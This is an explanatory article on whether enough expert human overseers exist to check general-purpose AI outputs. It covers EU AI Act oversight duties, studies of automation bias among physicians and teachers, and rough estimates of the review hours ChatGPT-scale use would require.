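# The scarcity and cost of expert human oversight of general-purpose AI

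## The argument that expert oversight is scarce and costly

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people monitor an AI system in use, judge what it does, and can correct, override or stop it. Legislators and companies rely on it as a safeguard against errors that testing missed. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, includes it. An overseer has to tell a good output from a bad one, and for many outputs that takes professional training. Some researchers therefore doubt that there will be enough suitable people, or that overseeing AI is a sensible use of their time.

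Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how many millilitres of paracetamol syrup to give a feverish three-year-old, and the chatbot replies with a number. To check it, someone has to know the dose by body weight, remember that pharmacies sell the syrup in more than one strength, and think to ask whether the child has already had another medicine with the same ingredient. A pharmacist or a paediatrician does this routinely, but the parent can't. An employee of the chatbot company with a week's training could compare the number with a leaflet. They would catch a misplaced decimal point, but probably wouldn't notice a question the chatbot should have asked. The pharmacist's training, in turn, doesn't help when the next user asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, or when the one after that pastes in a database query that deletes the wrong rows.

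### Three forms of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. On this definition, an organisation has to assign somebody to oversight. That person also needs the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it.

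The work takes three main forms, which differ in when the overseer acts and in how many expert hours they use up.

In one form of oversight, an expert reviews each output before it takes effect. For example, a pharmacist must read and approve a chatbot's answer before a parent sees it. Every output takes some of an expert's time, so the hours of review grow in proportion to use, and the user has to wait.

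Another is live monitoring, in which the system acts on its own while the overseer watches and can step in. The hours required depend on how long the system runs and how much of its activity one person can follow at once. The overseer also has to be fast enough to step in. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too quickly for anyone to supervise as it happens. They also argue that when language models change the code of complex software, watching the changes achieves little because the software's own developers often don't understand what a change will do. Speed is also a problem with the paracetamol answer, because the parent will have read the reply by the time an overseer has looked up the strength of the syrup.

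The last form is the sampling audit, in which overseers review a sample of past outputs to estimate the quality of the rest. It is usually the cheapest, because the sample doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of outputs. It doesn't help the parent who has already received a wrong answer, though it may protect later ones if the developer fixes the fault. It is also likely to miss rare errors. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 answers will probably not appear in a random sample of 1,000. It also still matters who does the auditing because, as Manheim and Homewood note, an audit of past logs only works if the auditing procedure can identify what went wrong.

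Manheim and Homewood prefer to call preventive and real-time intervention "control", and mostly keep "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. The AI Act uses "human oversight" more broadly. The broader sense is more practical for counting expert hours, because preventive intervention, real-time intervention and later review all draw on the same people.

Real arrangements mix forms of oversight. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding in head scans and gives each scan a probability score. Radiologists or emergency clinicians read the marks and decide on treatment. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. This one tool requires a fair amount of skilled labour, but nearly all of it comes from a single area of medicine.

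### Why general-purpose AI is harder to staff

General-purpose AI can be used in many areas. *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, distinguishes a model from a system. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. A general-purpose AI system is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of another system. A chatbot that runs on a large language model is a familiar example.

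A hospital that buys the scan tool knows in advance which profession has to supply the overseer, but a company that runs a chatbot doesn't know until each question arrives. To review answers with experts, the company would need specialists in pharmacy, tenancy law, databases and many other fields, and a way to send each answer to the right person. Sorting the answers also takes judgment, because a question about herbal tea may really be about drug interactions. Six idle lawyers can't check the paracetamol answer when no pharmacist is free, so the company would have to keep spare capacity in every field.

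When other firms build a developer's model into their own products, the developer may not see the outputs. Finding experts to review them then falls to a large number of separate organisations, many of which will never have employed a specialist such as a pharmacist.

### The argument of 2023

The best short statement of the problem comes from *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), by four academics in law, economics and management. The paper, written in November 2023 while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, calls the Act's reliance on human oversight "highly problematic" and gives several reasons.

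Some of those reasons would hold even if experts were free and plentiful. AI systems produce too many outcomes for people to evaluate each one, so overseers must work from samples, and samples miss rare failures. People react slowly, so they may detect a bad outcome too late to prevent it. Content moderation can leave lasting psychological distress. People may not be able to judge whether an algorithm works as intended, and many systems are already more accurate than most humans. After this comes the argument about experts, which breaks down into four premises:

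1. Human oversight may work well enough only when experts with domain knowledge carry it out.
2. Given the scale and scope of AI systems, and of general-purpose systems especially, there will be substantial demand for such experts.
3. The opportunity cost of using them will be large. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other thing an expert could have done with the same hour.
4. Overseeing an algorithm is at best not very interesting, and probably harms the overseer's mental health.

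The paper concludes, in the heading of that part, that regulation should focus more on data and less on human oversight. It proposes relying mainly on liability for harm in place of human oversight.

In the original wording, the dullness of the work is a reason for its high cost. Unpleasant work is harder to staff, which raises its price, but dullness also matters apart from cost. A bored overseer may miss errors, which weakens the oversight, and harm to overseers is bad even when the pay makes up for it. Dullness is therefore worth keeping as a separate premise.

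The paper's passage about experts is three sentences long and has no footnotes. The nearest citations support neighbouring claims, and only loosely. The paper cites work by Steiger and colleagues for the distress of overseers, but that work is about commercial content moderators, whose job is very different from that of a pharmacist checking answers about doses. It cites Jakesch and colleagues for the doubt about human judgment, but they studied how people try to recognise AI-written text, which is a different skill from knowing whether the text is right. For the accuracy of AI, it cites a paper on GPT-4 passing the bar exam, which is one exam in one field. The paper critiques an entire draft law and gives human oversight only about a paragraph. These gaps don't make the argument wrong, but anyone who wants to rely on it has to find the evidence elsewhere.

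Observation could show any of the four premises to be false, although two of them also involve a choice. Researchers can test whether oversight needs domain experts by giving the same outputs to experts and lay people. But somebody has to decide what counts as "well enough", since an error rate that is tolerable in recipe suggestions is not tolerable in doses of children's medicine. The size of the demand depends on how many outputs there are, how long each takes to check, and what share of them a regulator or company chooses to check. The opportunity cost should show up in what experts earn and in what work goes undone when they move to AI. To find out about boredom and mental health, researchers would have to study overseers.

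Even if every premise is true, the conclusion follows only with three further premises. The first is that the supply of experts will not keep up with demand. Companies create substantial demand for accountants too, and universities and professional bodies train them. The second is that expert oversight costs more than it is worth, which depends on how the harm an expert hour prevents compares with what the same hour would achieve elsewhere. An hour of an anaesthetist's time is expensive, but hospitals pay for it because of what would happen without one. The third is that liability would work better than expert oversight. Liability also requires someone who can establish that an answer was wrong, though only in cases that end in a dispute.

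### What the AI Act requires

The law that Kretschmer and colleagues were criticising has since passed, and it asks for less expert labour than their argument might suggest.

Its main provision on the subject is Article 14. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, consolidated to July 2026, the duty falls first on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. "As appropriate and proportionate", the design must enable overseers to:

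- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

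The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, which preserves the records a sampling audit needs. Otherwise they can organise their own resources as they choose.

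With one exception, neither article sets a number of overseers, a share of outputs to review or a minimum time per review. The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act therefore requires the most labour-intensive form of oversight for only one kind of output. For everything else, a deployer can choose among review, live monitoring and audits, provided that the resulting oversight is effective and fits the risk.

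These duties apply to high-risk uses, not to every answer a chatbot gives. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples, and states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. A company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person to the process, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

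The parent who asked about paracetamol is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A dosing tool that a company sells to hospitals as a medical device could well be high-risk through the product route. An ordinary chatbot is harder to classify, because its classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider describes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit how far a provider can use this to its advantage. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them. The draft does exempt a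 chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice, as EPD reports in *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026). The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the draft's approach survives, a chatbot marketed for any purpose could carry the full set of high-risk duties, which would bring the law closer to the situation Kretschmer and colleagues had in mind. Without that approach, the legal demand for overseers is a small fraction of the number needed to check chatbot answers in general.

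None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

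The list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Two other changes do affect oversight. The Commission may now limit certain requirements for AI in regulated products, including those of Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The amendment also softens the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

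"Competence" in Article 26 is therefore the word that matters most for the supply of experts, but the article does not define it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is supposed to be, and judging by the text of the two articles, she has a point. The Commission has a mandate to issue guidelines on both articles. Technical standards may also help, but the October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists only one published so far, on quality management. For now, a deployer whose system answers medical questions must decide for itself whether a competent overseer needs a medical qualification.

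## Whether overseers need domain expertise, and whether it is enough

The first premise of Kretschmer and colleagues is that good oversight requires domain experts, people trained in the subject of the AI's output. It doesn't follow that an expert will catch the errors. The predicted shortage of experts disappears if lay people oversee as well as experts do. If experts mostly fail too, hiring more of them won't help. That would also strengthen the case for relying less on human oversight, though for a reason other than scarcity.

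### Subject knowledge, alertness and authority

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer has to meet. The overseer needs causal power, meaning that their actions can change what the system does or what follows from it. They need "epistemic access", which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. They need self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention. And they have to want to reduce the risk. Domain expertise helps only with epistemic access, and doesn't provide all of it.

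Epistemic access also requires knowing how AI systems go wrong. Language models invent references, and they give wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones. A pharmacist with thirty years of experience may never have met a colleague who does that. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports observations of researchers testing an AI system on scholarly papers from their own fields. They designed questions to probe the system at several levels, and one researcher checked whether an answer came from a paper's main text or its figures. Anyone could learn these habits, but another researcher needed knowledge of the field to notice that the system had missed that two states were mutually exclusive.

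Warning people that an AI can make mistakes seems to make them slightly more alert, but they still have to work out which outputs are wrong. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of an AI that made mistakes. Afterwards, 93% of those who had been warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The warned group estimated the error rate at 24.4% on average, which was not significantly different from the other group's 20.5%.

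Domain expertise also does not make people check an AI's work. Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing healthcare AI at Columbia University's School of Nursing, told Fortune (2026) that an AI tool he used to polish a paper had inserted a fabricated source. He learned this only when the journal asked about the reference, although he knew the subject, knew about invented references, and had full authority over his manuscript.

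Authority is the easiest of these to overlook, because an organisation can grant it on paper. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer by default. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose in a chatbot's message but can't hold the message back has expertise but no causal power. A product manager might be able to switch the chatbot off without knowing the correct dose. Article 26 of the AI Act makes roughly the same distinction by requiring competence, training and authority. Of these, only competence clearly draws on the limited supply of professionals.

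### When checking is easier than producing

Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a fraction of a second. Checking is easy here because the test doesn't depend on how the answer was found, and an answer that passes can't be wrong in some other way. If most AI outputs were like this, a lay overseer with the right tool would be enough.

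Most tests cover only some of the possible errors, and omissions are especially hard to catch. To find out whether a two-page summary of a medical record has left out an allergy, someone has to read the record, which is most of the work of writing the summary. A chatbot that never asks about a child's other medicines has also made an error of omission, and nothing in its answer points to it.

Four cases show how much depends on the particular error.

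An overseer who reads only English can check some features of a medicine leaflet that an AI has translated into Spanish, such as whether the numbers match and whether any paragraphs are missing. If the AI left the phrase "once a day" in English, it will look reassuring to the overseer, but *once* is the Spanish word for eleven. Having a second system translate the leaflet back into English would expose many errors, but that system might guess the intended meaning and return "once a day", which would hide this one. A bilingual reader would catch the error but, without medical training, might still miss a wrong term for a dosage form. Checking this one page can therefore require both language and medical expertise.

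The easy part of checking a legal citation is finding out whether the case exists, which anyone with access to a database can do without legal training. Yet lawyers keep citing invented cases because they don't make this check, which would take them minutes. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a list of court decisions about AI-invented material, told Scientific American that the number had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*).

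Checking whether a real case supports a point requires someone to read the judgment and understand how far its reasoning applies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had language models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public procurement. The written part requires candidates to draft a judgment. None of the models produced one that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions, and every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. Yet the drafts looked correct and well written at first, even to the expert jury, which changed its mind on closer reading. A lay reader could have spent just as long on the drafts without noticing the problems.

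Some recipes need an expert overseer and others don't. A home cook can check an AI's pancake recipe by making it and tasting the result, because a failure is quick and obvious and wastes only a few ingredients. Tasting doesn't work as a check on a recipe for bottled green beans that recommends boiling the jars in an ordinary pan. Boiling water doesn't get hot enough to destroy the spores that cause botulism, and contaminated beans can look, smell and taste normal. To catch that error, the overseer needs to know some food microbiology.

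When a proof is machine-checked, a small program verifies that every step follows from the ones before, so no mathematician has to. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what its author intended, but that statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

These cases count against any rule that assigns overseers by type of document. The choice of overseer should depend on the error that somebody needs to rule out, and one output can contain several kinds of error.

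### Comparing experts with other people

GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), the best-known measurement of the gap between experts and capable outsiders, is a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of them correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%. So for hard scientific questions, search was a poor substitute for training. Language models have since overtaken the experts on this test, but the comparison between people still holds. However, GPQA measures how well people answer questions rather than how well they check answers, which can be easier.

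There is less recent evidence comparing how experts and laypeople assess AI output. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' replies to typical patient questions. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness, potential harm and whether the reply conveyed the right urgency. For ChatGPT, replies that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. For Google's Gemini, laypeople tended to trust replies more when physicians rated them more accurate. Patients would need to know which pattern applied before they could use their trust in a reply to judge its accuracy. The correlations might not hold in a larger study, since there were only fifteen raters, most of the laypeople were young Europeans and most of the physicians were still in training. The two groups also answered different questions, so the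 experiment doesn't show how many medical errors the laypeople would have caught if asked to look for them.

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) summarises research by Shekar and colleagues, who found that patients often overtrust AI-generated medical advice regardless of its accuracy, and sometimes prefer it to a doctor's. Its literature review also describes clinicians who rated AI responses highly overall but still identified dangerous ones, including replies that disregarded suicidal thoughts, gave incorrect emergency helpline details or endorsed detoxing at home. An overseer would need clinical knowledge to recognise that detoxing at home can kill some patients, though anyone could check a helpline number by ringing it.

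*When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, argues that experts have internal standards, so an implausible recommendation feels wrong to them and prompts a second look. A lay user sees only fluency and structure, so an error that affects neither won't prompt them to check. The essay concludes that experts' tendency to trust machines is dangerous but "somewhat bounded".

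That seems right for implausible errors, but it applies less clearly to plausible ones, and AI systems have become very good at producing text that experts find plausible. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internal-medicine physicians read pairs of case discussions, one by a physician writing for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the other by an AI system named CaBot. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials (26%), well below the 50% expected by chance. Their idea of what AI text looks like evidently misled them, and one saw "AI speech patterns" in the human's text. Still unaware of the source, they also rated CaBot's discussions higher for the quality of the diagnosis, its justification and the citations.

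If CaBot's discussions were better, the ratings were not errors of judgment. Even so, the result means that an overseer can't save time by reading closely only when a text seems machine-made or careless.

### When experts defer to the machine

Automation bias affects professionals as well as lay people. An older experiment, recounted in The Transmitter, found that other kinds of suggestion can sway experts too. Researchers gave estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, listings with manipulated prices. The false prices shifted the agents' valuations as much as they shifted undergraduates'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it and pointed to the property's features and their own judgment.

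A more recent experiment shows how far physicians defer to an AI, and why. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an AI assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, including 20 with at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer.

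The physicians' accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31.

When the physicians judged that no source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 decisions, but when they thought at least one source did support it, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so wrong answers with plausible sources may have been harder to recognise for reasons other than trust in the source. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that citations will make expert review quick and safe. Citations do help on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw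 support in at least one source and on 65.8% of the others. But an overseer who learns to rely on that pattern will be most likely to accept a wrong answer when a source seems to support it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) used a task with almost no difficulty to isolate the effect of telling experts that a judgment came from AI. In the experiment, 1,339 working teachers in Greece each saw one student exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For others only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. Teachers were randomly told that the proposal came from either a colleague or an AI grader. They then gave their own grade, and the study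 measured how far it was from the fair one.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points away from the fair grade on average, and those who believed it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. After adjustment for the teachers' subjects and counties, the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred most clearly to the harsh AI grade, although the differences between subgroups are uncertain.

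In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that the effect appears only with harsh grades because people take strictness as a sign of competence in a machine. The teachers' ratings are consistent with this, since perceived ability statistically accounts for about 73% of the effect. But the teachers gave those ratings after grading, so having left a grade unchanged may have led them to think better of whoever proposed it.

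The experiment is strong evidence that experts can fail on an easy task, but it is limited as evidence about expertise. The answers were already marked, so a lay person could have found the fair grade by simple counting. The study included no lay people, so it can't show whether teachers deferred more or less than others would have. The stakes were also low, with a €0.50 donation to charity per completed survey. The AI label explains only part of the problem, because the proposed grade itself influenced teachers much more than the belief that it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh grade still finished, on average, almost half as far from the fair grade as the proposal had been.

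Findings like these support a broader criticism of policies that require human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. They include the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Canadian rules under which a human must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green finds two flaws in such policies. First, people can't reliably do what the policies require, according to most of the research he reviews. Second, requiring oversight therefore lends legitimacy to faulty algorithms and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame onto the front-line employee who approved the result.

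Green's criticism covers decisions by judges, social workers and police officers, who are experts in their fields, so he is denying that expertise is enough. He proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

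Green's criticism may apply less to a chatbot's answers, because many of the tools he discusses predict something about a person, such as the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. A judge can't check that prediction against an event that hasn't happened yet, whereas a pharmacist can look up a dose. The evidence on oversight is also less one-sided than Green's summary suggests. Sterz and colleagues, who take his criticism seriously, call the research mixed and cite cases in which operators identified errors in automated systems. Green's demand for evidence still applies despite these objections. An organisation that assigns a physician to approve AI answers has to find out whether the physician catches the errors, for instance by testing the physician on answers with known mistakes.

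### When the AI is more accurate than the overseer

So far the overseer has been someone who knows better than the machine, at least when paying attention. That is no longer a safe assumption in parts of medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case in steps. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as results come in.

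The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

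The cases were simulated, and the physicians were generalists working alone. A hospital would refer many such patients to a specialist in the rare disease. The study also compared the physicians with MAI-DxO rather than asking them to review its diagnoses. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still recognise that the proposed one doesn't fit the blood results. So the 36% figure doesn't measure how often these physicians would have caught the system's errors, which remains unknown.

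Simple arithmetic shows how good a reviewer would have to be. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the overseer replaces with wrong ones. The accuracy of the two together is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*.

The overseer improves the result only if *s*, the share of the AI's right answers they spoil, is smaller than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, where *c* is the share of its errors they correct and *a* is the share of answers it gets right. Suppose the overseer corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 83% of the time, they do more harm than good once they spoil more than about 10% of its right answers. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%, or one right answer in 200. As the AI gets better, an expert has to become very reluctant to overrule it, and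 will therefore tend to let more real errors through.

The counts from the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues fit this formula. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while physicians using it were right in 82.6%. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors, about a third, but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, about 10%. At that rate of correction, they would have matched CORA's accuracy if they had gone wrong in just under 5% of those cases. Automation bias did some damage, but most of the loss came from physicians who distrusted CORA's correct advice and stuck to their initial wrong answers.

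Fact-checkers have shown the same weakness. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which fact-checkers were given an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone, although they could have matched it by copying its verdict.

Counting right answers ignores how much harm each error does. An overseer who replaces ten correct diagnoses of mild eczema with slightly wrong ones, but catches one missed melanoma, has lowered accuracy and probably saved a life. If the aim of oversight is to reduce harm, as Gaube and colleagues define it, the formula should weight each error by its consequences. An expert may be more useful checking for a few dangerous outcomes than judging every answer.

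Experts can also know things that the system doesn't. An earlier experiment, summarised in The Living Library's *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and contextual information about the case. The context improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so, because the radiologists made mistakes in combining them with what they already believed. The experts' advantage will shrink where AI systems gain access to the same context, as MAI-DxO does in simulation by asking for it. It remains for anything that nobody has recorded, such as how ill a child looks to the doctor in the room.

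Groups that combine people and AI can also be more accurate than either alone. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, who used more than 2,100 written case descriptions with known diagnoses. They took over 40,000 diagnoses from medical professionals and five leading AI models, and simulated individuals or groups pooling their answers. Mixed groups were the most accurate. Pooling differs from review because every member decides separately, so errors that humans and AI don't share can cancel out, whereas a reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer may drift towards it. However, pooling requires each person to make the full diagnosis, so the AI saves them no time.

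AI help appears less useful for checking other people's research. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of assessing whether results in quantitative social science can be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI but no better than teams without it, which suggests that success at this kind of checking depended mainly on the human experts.

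Whether an expert adds anything therefore differs from task to task, and it will change as models improve. A hospital that wants to know has to test the AI alone, the physicians alone and the two together on its own cases. Few organisations that rely on human oversight have a reason to run the comparison with the AI alone, since it is the one most likely to embarrass them by showing that their overseers add nothing.

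### Where the premise holds

The premise that overseers need domain expertise is too broad, because a lay person can check many outputs by trying them out safely or running a test that covers the errors that matter. Expertise is necessary when an untrained reader can't see that an output is wrong, no available test would reveal the error, and the harm would come before events exposed it. Examples include advice on a child's medicine or on bottling beans, a translated leaflet, and a claim that a court judgment supports a legal argument. The direct evidence is limited, since it depends on small studies of lay readers and on GPQA, but the reasoning is hard to dispute, because people can't detect a conflict with facts they don't know.

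Expertise is also enough for a smaller group of outputs, where the expert can settle the question from the material at hand and is right more often than the AI when they overrule it. For example, a pharmacist who has the child's details can settle whether a dose is safe, and a lawyer who has the judgment open can usually tell whether it supports the point. Both still have to do the check, which professionals often skip, as the invented citations show, and they need the authority to act on what they find. They will probably also do better if they form their own view before they see the AI's.

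A very hard diagnosis requires expertise that most doctors don't have. The generalists in Microsoft's study were qualified physicians who had reference books, but on this evidence few organisations would want them to overrule the system on a rare disease. Overruling it with good reason would take a specialist in that disease, and a country may have only a few.

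## How many hours of expert review general-purpose AI would need

The second premise of Kretschmer and colleagues is that AI systems will create substantial demand for expert overseers. Their paper doesn't estimate how many, but a rough estimate needs only four quantities:

expert hours = outputs × share needing expertise × share reviewed × time per review

Suppose AI systems produce one billion outputs a day, 1% of them need expert review, and each review takes five minutes. Experts would have to complete 10 million reviews a day, which would take about 833,000 hours. If each expert reviews for six hours a day, this would require about 139,000 experts on duty every day of the year. If each expert works 220 days a year, the total workforce would need to be about 230,000.

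### What current usage implies

One billion outputs a day is a round number, and ChatGPT alone passed it some time ago. By mid-2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users, they were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry in an interview summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). If the average user still sends as many messages as in 2025, and each message gets one reply, ChatGPT now produces about 4.3 billion outputs a day.

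The average may have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, but hundreds of millions of new users pull the average down. Health questions provide a rough check on the total. In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put them at more than 5% of all messages and "billions of messages each week". If the share was close to 5%, one billion health messages a week would imply 2.9 billion messages a day in total, and two billion would imply 5.7 billion. An estimate of 4.3 billion is therefore plausible, though it leaves out every other company's chatbot.

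The table shows what happens to the illustration when the factors change. The last column assumes 220 working days a year.

| Case | Outputs a day | Share needing expertise | Share of those reviewed | Minutes per review | Expert hours a day | Experts on duty | Experts employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 billion | 1% | all | 5 | 833,000 | 139,000 | 230,000 |
| ChatGPT, estimated | 4.3 billion | 1% | all | 5 | 3.6 million | 600,000 | 990,000 |
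| Every health message | 4.3 billion | 5% | all | 5 | 18 million | 3 million | 5 million |
| Slower reviews | 4.3 billion | 1% | all | 30 | 21.5 million | 3.6 million | 5.9 million |
| Fewer outputs need experts | 4.3 billion | 0.1% | all | 5 | 360,000 | 60,000 | 99,000 |
| One in a hundred reviewed | 4.3 billion | 1% | 1% | 5 | 36,000 | 6,000 | 9,900 |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 840,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons and 860,000 for lawyers. The illustration would require more than a quarter as many reviewers as the country has physicians, and the ChatGPT estimate would require more reviewers than the country has physicians. World Health Organization researchers estimated that there were 12.7 million doctors worldwide in 2020. Reviewing every health message would occupy about four in ten of them full time.

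More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). If physicians spent five minutes reviewing one answer for each of these people every week, they would need 25 million hours a week. That would take about 833,000 physicians, each reviewing answers for 30 hours a week. OpenAI works with "hundreds of physicians", who help improve the model by writing test scenarios and criteria for grading its answers. There are far too few of them to check what it tells individual people.

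Time per review is probably the least certain of the four factors. A pharmacist might confirm a dose in one minute, whereas a lawyer who has to read a judgment might need an hour. A contract and a one-line answer also each count as one output, so the hours of review can rise even if the number of messages doesn't. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. In mathematics and software, AI systems already produce work faster than experts can check it.

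### Most outputs don't need an expert

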